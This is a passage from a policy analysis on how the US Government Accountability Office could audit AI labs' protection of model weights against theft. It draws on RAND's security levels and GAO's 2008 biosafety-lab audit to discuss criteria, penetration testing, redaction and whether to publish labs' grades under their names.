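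| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Outside reviews, rewards for reporting flaws | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Constant testing, plus an elite outside team that can see the design and code | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Repeated attempts to extract the weights | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for unknown software flaws | Eight |

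RAND described these benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5.

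GAO could most easily defend criteria from the lower levels, but the theft that would probably worry Congress most, by a foreign government, falls under the upper levels. SL3 seems the best place to start because it covers insiders and serious criminals, and GAO could explain the reason for each measure to a skeptical lab. A lab that fails SL3 presumably couldn't stop a foreign intelligence service either.

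Newer documents fill some of the gaps, but none that GAO could simply adopt:

- **The industry draft for SL5.** Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an addition to the security catalog that federal agencies already use, so GAO's auditors would find the format familiar. It would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection and physically limit how fast data can leave, so that copying a huge file would take too long. But this version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, with a target of 2028 or 2029. It also leaves open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.
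- **The federal draft on AI data centers.** Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, wrote this for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which took comments until September 25. It is voluntary for companies. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), it leaves the site perimeter, buildings, supply chain and personnel to a related project, so it could not serve as the only criteria for an audit that covers insiders.
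- **The Pentagon's framework.** In the fiscal 2026 defense law, Congress told the Pentagon to create a way of assessing the security of AI it buys, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. This could become binding on suppliers, but a lab's unreleased models might fall outside it.

The SL5 draft thanks security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. Their involvement makes the measures more realistic, but a critic could fairly say that the labs helped write the standard they would be audited against. If GAO used the draft, it should get comments from specialists who don't work for the labs or sell to them.

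### What GAO does without a binding standard

GAO can write its own criteria, as it did for *Biosafety Laboratories* (2008). The report covered five labs that worked with agents such as the Ebola and smallpox viruses. Federal rules required each lab to have a security plan based on its own risk assessment but did not require any particular fence, camera or guard. GAO therefore drew up a list of 15 perimeter controls from its own expertise and commonly accepted security principles.

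Three labs had 15, 14 and 13 of the controls, and the other two had four and three. At one of those two, GAO staff watched a pedestrian walk into the building through an unguarded loading dock. CDC, which regulated the labs, had approved both labs' security plans.

The Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department, asked what research supported the 15 controls, which experts GAO had consulted, and whether anyone had peer reviewed the list. GAO replied that the controls were a baseline, that many were common sense, and that it had used the same survey before.

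That answer works well for the loading dock but less well for a window at the other weak lab. GAO's criterion was that no exterior window should give direct access to the lab. The lab's head of research objected that the windows were more than seven feet above the ground, bulletproof, barred and alarmed. In its follow-up, *Biosafety Laboratories* (2009), GAO answered that people on a nearby roof could see in and that the window was not blast proof. Those may be weaknesses, but neither is quite the direct access that the criterion described.

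With AI labs, GAO could avoid much of this argument by publishing its criteria before collecting any results. The labs and outside experts could then object to a measure without knowing which labs would fail it.

GAO can also report the lack of a standard as a finding. Security officials at the two weak biology labs told GAO that management had little incentive to improve because the labs already met CDC's requirements. GAO recommended that CDC require specific perimeter controls at all such labs. GAO could similarly recommend that Congress or an agency set minimum security rules for AI labs.

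### The evidence

The audit should begin with a list of every copy of the weights. RAND warned that a thief can use a poorly protected copy even if the lab guards the main one well. Researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI.

The auditors would then find out which people and systems can read each copy. They would need access records, network settings, staff vetting files and contracts with cloud companies, as well as interviews with the engineers who use the weights every day. The number of people with access is worth reporting to Congress, even though experts disagree about what it should be. Some told RAND that it should be in the low tens, while others thought such a sharp cut was unnecessary or impractical.

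RAND counted 38 ways to attack a lab, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery. An audit limited to computer settings would miss several of them. GAO's biology review was also limited. It excluded insiders and cybersecurity and did not test whether the controls worked. A strong perimeter does little to stop someone who works at the lab. The Army's lab at Fort Detrick was among the three with strong perimeters. In July 2008, while GAO's review was under way, a scientist there killed himself as prosecutors prepared to charge him with murder over the anthrax letters, according to an Associated Press story in SecurityInfoWatch, *Security lax at high-level research facilities* (2008).

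### Who should try to break in

Documents and interviews can show that a lab has a control but not that it works. The most direct test would leave the real weights where they are and use a dummy file of the same size, stored in the same place with the same protections. Testers would try to get the dummy file out, first as outsiders and then with an ordinary employee's account.

GAO could run this test itself. It would choose the targets, see everything the testers saw, and not depend on anyone the lab had hired. But GAO would need people who can attack some of the world's most complex computer systems without disrupting them. RAND expects an elite team with substantial funding at SL3, and experience dealing with intelligence agencies at SL4. GAO's published audits give good evidence that its staff can find bad settings and missing updates, but much less evidence that they can imitate a foreign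 intelligence service.

GAO could instead review tests by specialists, as it did for the 2018 weapons report. The specialists would probably be better attackers than GAO's own staff, and the audit would need fewer GAO staff. But, as in the weapons audit, GAO would see only the attacks the specialists had tried. A lab that pays for its own test can also exclude its weakest network or stop the test early, and a testing company that hopes for more business may not object.

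Congress could reduce that conflict by having the government supply the testers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. Their strictest option for AI includes independent government penetration tests, in which testers try to break in with permission. Their two lighter options rely on outside assessors and regular scans for flaws. GAO couldn't just use the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's existing tests, because those mainly measure what models can do.

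GAO should probably set the rules of the test and choose the specialists, either from government or from a company with no stake in the result. GAO staff should watch the test, get the raw records as well as the summary, and repeat some of the simpler checks themselves. The lab could ask the testers to avoid a system that might fail dangerously, but GAO would report to Congress that the testers had left it out.

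### Does GAO have the people, clearances and time?

GAO already has cybersecurity auditors and investigators, and it has used both on sensitive subjects. Its 2008 report credits nine people with the biology review. But that review checked for fences and guards at five sites, which is far easier than tracing every copy of a model across several data centers. GAO could bring in specialists for the break-in test, but it would need enough expertise of its own to notice anything they missed. That will be harder if GAO's staff shrinks in fiscal 2027, as Brown expects.

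GAO's classified reports show that some of its staff have security clearances. A clearance lets an auditor read a secret document but doesn't oblige an intelligence agency to hand it over. The president can also stop GAO from suing for foreign intelligence records. This matters for SL4 and SL5 because auditors can't judge a defense against foreign hackers without knowing what those hackers can do. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An audit based only on public cases would therefore make a lab look safer than it is.

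For SL3, GAO could rely much more on public knowledge and its own work. For the higher levels, it would need the National Security Agency's help, which would be easier to get if Congress required it.

GAO spent nine months on the biology labs, about ten on the four chatbots, 15 on the Pentagon's weapons and 20 producing the restricted report on veterans' health data. AI companies can release several models in that time, but this is less of a problem than it seems because a lab's buildings, networks and access rules usually outlast a model. Thiergart and colleagues note that secure facilities and hardware need years of planning.

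Individual security settings can change in a day, so GAO would need to follow a full audit with short reviews. Its follow-up review of the two biology labs with weak security ran from January to March 2009, though the report didn't come out until that summer. GAO could do a similar review when an AI lab opens a data center or trains a much more capable model.

The criteria may change during an audit too. A NIST official said in May that the agency would release drafts of its AI security guidelines one at a time because companies were already adopting AI, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). GAO should use the same version throughout an audit and report any later change that would alter a grade.

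### The judgment

GAO could grade a lab by counting its controls, the method it used in 2008, but the total can mislead. A lab could have 14 of 15 controls and still lack a lock on a second copy of the weights. RAND cautioned that extra spending on one kind of defense does not make up for a gap in another. GAO should therefore base the grade on the lab's weakest category rather than the average.

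GAO could grade a lab at SL3, for example, only if it met the SL3 criteria in every category and the testers failed to get the dummy file out. The lab should be able to argue that a different measure works equally well, since RAND expected labs to adapt its benchmarks. But GAO would need to see that measure tested, because otherwise a lab could explain away each failure.

As with the chatbot tests, a failed attempt to extract the file would prove less than a successful one, so "SL3 criteria met, and testers failed to extract the file in four weeks" would be a fairer description than "secure".

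### Who would mark the report

When GAO audits a federal agency, the agency marks what the public can't read. At a private lab, most of the evidence would come from the company, and who decides what to withhold would depend on the material.

- **Classified information.** The agency that classified it would decide. This would cover intelligence about foreign hackers or any secret work the lab does for the government.
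- **Trade secrets.** These might include the design of a training system or an unreleased chip. The 1974 energy law made GAO keep trade secrets out of its public reports, and an AI law should probably do the same. But the law should define them narrowly, so that a lab can't use the term for a flaw that merely embarrasses it.
- **The company's other claims.** A lab might argue that a passage would help an attacker or scare off customers. GAO should take the attacker seriously and disregard the customers, because a report that omitted everything bad for business would be useless to them.

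The lab should see a draft, mark the passages it wants removed and give a reason for each. GAO would decide what to remove, except for classified information, and would send any unresolved objections to the committee with the full report. This process would be stricter than the one for agencies. It would need a deadline so that a lab could not delay publication by marking the draft slowly.

An AI lab also needs a fair chance to correct mistakes in the audit report. The head of research at the biology lab with the disputed window complained that nobody had let its officials respond to the 2008 report. For the follow-up, GAO sent both labs with weak security the relevant parts of the draft and discussed their replies.

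### How the anonymous biology labs lost their anonymity

GAO's 2008 report referred to the biology labs as Labs A to E because the Department of Health and Human Services, citing security, asked GAO not to name them. On October 16, the day GAO released the report, the Associated Press identified the two weak labs as the Southwest Foundation for Biomedical Research in San Antonio and Georgia State University in Atlanta.

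According to SecurityInfoWatch, the AP worked this out from details in GAO's report and said that others who knew such labs could do the same. The AP did not explain which details it had used, but a reader could have narrowed the possibilities by elimination. Only five such labs were operating, and GAO disclosed that the federal government owned two of them. GAO also said that the three strong labs had to follow extra security rules from the agencies that owned or controlled them. The two federal labs, CDC's and the Army's, were therefore almost certainly among the strong ones. If so, the two weak labs were among the other three, in San Antonio, Atlanta and Galveston, which cuts the possible pairs from ten to three.

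The labs' own reactions are better evidence that the AP identified them correctly. The San Antonio lab's president told the AP that GAO "would like us to do some fairly significant things". A Georgia State spokeswoman did not confirm that its lab was in the report, but two days later the university said it had added numerous security controls since GAO's assessment and was addressing the remaining issues, according to CIDRAP News' *GAO says tighter security needed at two BSL-4 labs* (2008). Katsnelson's *Pathogen labs lack security* also named both labs, but it took the names from the AP, so it is not independent confirmation. GAO referred to the labs only by letter, even in 2009, but the AP's identification is very probably correct.

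GAO called the San Antonio lab "one of the weakest" and found one fewer control at the other weak lab. The AP was therefore slightly wrong to report that investigators called the San Antonio lab the most vulnerable of the five.

GAO made the labs easier to recognize by using the same letter for each one throughout, which let readers combine a lab's score, surroundings, guards and building into a profile. Once the AP had matched a profile to a name, readers could link everything GAO had written about that lab to it, including the window into the room where staff handled deadly germs. GAO's 2009 follow-up also described Lab B as a military facility, which identified it because only one of the five labs belonged to the Army. That mistake probably did little harm because Lab B had all 15 controls, but it could have been serious for a poorly secured lab.

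### The rule against naming banks

Congress already bars GAO from identifying certain companies. Under section 714(c) of title 31, in the United States Code's *General authority* (2023), GAO's staff "may not disclose information identifying an open bank". The rule also protects bank customers and the companies that own banks. It covers any identifying information, not just names, in conversations as well as reports.

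The rule lets GAO's staff discuss a bank with its regulators and report an apparent crime to law enforcement. It doesn't limit what GAO can tell a congressional committee with jurisdiction. It stops protecting a bank's identity once the bank has closed, though it still protects most of the bank's customers.

This is a useful precedent for giving Congress more information than the public gets, but it would work badly if Congress copied it for AI labs. The United States has thousands of banks, so GAO can describe a problem at one without revealing which bank it is. With five labs, almost any interesting detail might count as "information identifying" one of them. GAO would have to publish very little or risk breaking the law.

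A later part of the same section is a better model. When GAO audits certain emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, it must at first withhold the borrowers' names and the amounts they borrowed, even from Congress. It must then release the full report one year after the lending program ends. An AI law could also set a fixed date for releasing the full report, but let Congress see the withheld details before then.

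### Five labs, two failures

Suppose GAO audits five invented labs: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. Cedar fails SL3 because too many employees can copy its weights. Elm fails because the testers got the dummy file out through a supplier's connection. The other three pass.

If GAO publishes only "two of five labs failed", a Birch customer who knows nothing else learns that Birch has a 40 percent chance of having failed. Moving to Dogwood wouldn't help, because Dogwood has the same chance. A company that uses two of the labs has a 70 percent chance that at least one failed. That gives the company a good reason to ask both labs questions, but no reason to prefer either.

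If GAO names the three labs that passed, readers can work out which two failed. They can also do so if GAO names no labs but Alder, Birch and Dogwood advertise their results. Those labs would have good reason to advertise, and the bank rule wouldn't stop them, because it applies only to GAO's staff. A public register of certified labs, as in the industry-led option that Mitch and colleagues describe, would also reveal which labs failed if all five had applied.

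A single detail can also identify a lab. If GAO writes that a failing lab stores weights at a data center abroad, and only Cedar has one, every competitor will know that the lab is Cedar. The chance that each other lab also failed then falls from 40 to 25 percent. GAO could make identification less likely by reporting totals for each control across all the labs instead of a lettered profile of each lab. But even a total can reveal individual labs' results, since "none of the five" describes every lab.

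Anonymity may also keep customers, rather than attackers, from learning which labs are weak. A foreign intelligence service can find out by probing all five labs itself, which a hospital choosing a chatbot can't do.

### Four ways to publish the result

The table compares four options for the example. Under all four, Congress would get the full report immediately, and the public version would not describe how to exploit a flaw.

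| Option | What the public would read | Protection | Usefulness | Pressure to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous results | Two of five labs failed SL3 | Fair, if no details leak and the passing labs stay quiet | Low for customers, higher for lawmakers considering a standard | Weak, because three good labs share the suspicion |
| Named grades at once | Cedar and Elm failed; the others passed | Weakest, because attackers learn where to look | High | Strong |
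| Named grades after repair | Cedar failed in March and passed a new test in September | Strong, if the repairs work | High, but late | Strong with a deadline, weak without one |
| Counts of fixes | The labs have carried out 31 of 40 recommendations, including five of the seven most urgent | Good, if GAO combines the labs | Moderate, because it shows progress but not how safe a lab is | Moderate |

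GAO could reasonably publish grades with the labs' names immediately if the failures were minor or if attackers already knew about them. For a serious failure, it is safer to wait until the lab has fixed the problem. But Elm might say that it needs two years to rebuild a data center, and without a deadline it could keep its grade secret by never finishing. GAO should therefore publish each grade when the lab passes a new test or on a date fixed in law, whichever comes first.

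Counts of fixes fit well with that delay. GAO could start by publishing one count for all the labs combined, with urgent fixes separated from routine ones, and update it every few months. It has published similar counts for federal agencies. Separate counts for each lab would be more useful but would soon show which labs had the most to fix.

The biology lab audit gives us reason not to expect too much from naming organizations. By March 2009, the lab that had started with three controls had six, with two more in progress, and the lab that had started with four also had six. GAO credited both with making progress on their own. We can't tell how much of this progress was due to the audit and how much to press coverage, and the San Antonio lab had told the AP that it was already looking at its perimeter. CDC, which GAO had named from the start, had taken only limited action on the recommendation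 to require specific controls.

A named grade would probably put more pressure on an AI lab than on CDC, because a lab's customers can leave. The pressure would be weaker on a lab whose customers care mostly about price or have no good alternative. For those labs, Congress would need to attach a consequence to the grade, such as making a lab that missed the deadline ineligible for new federal contracts.
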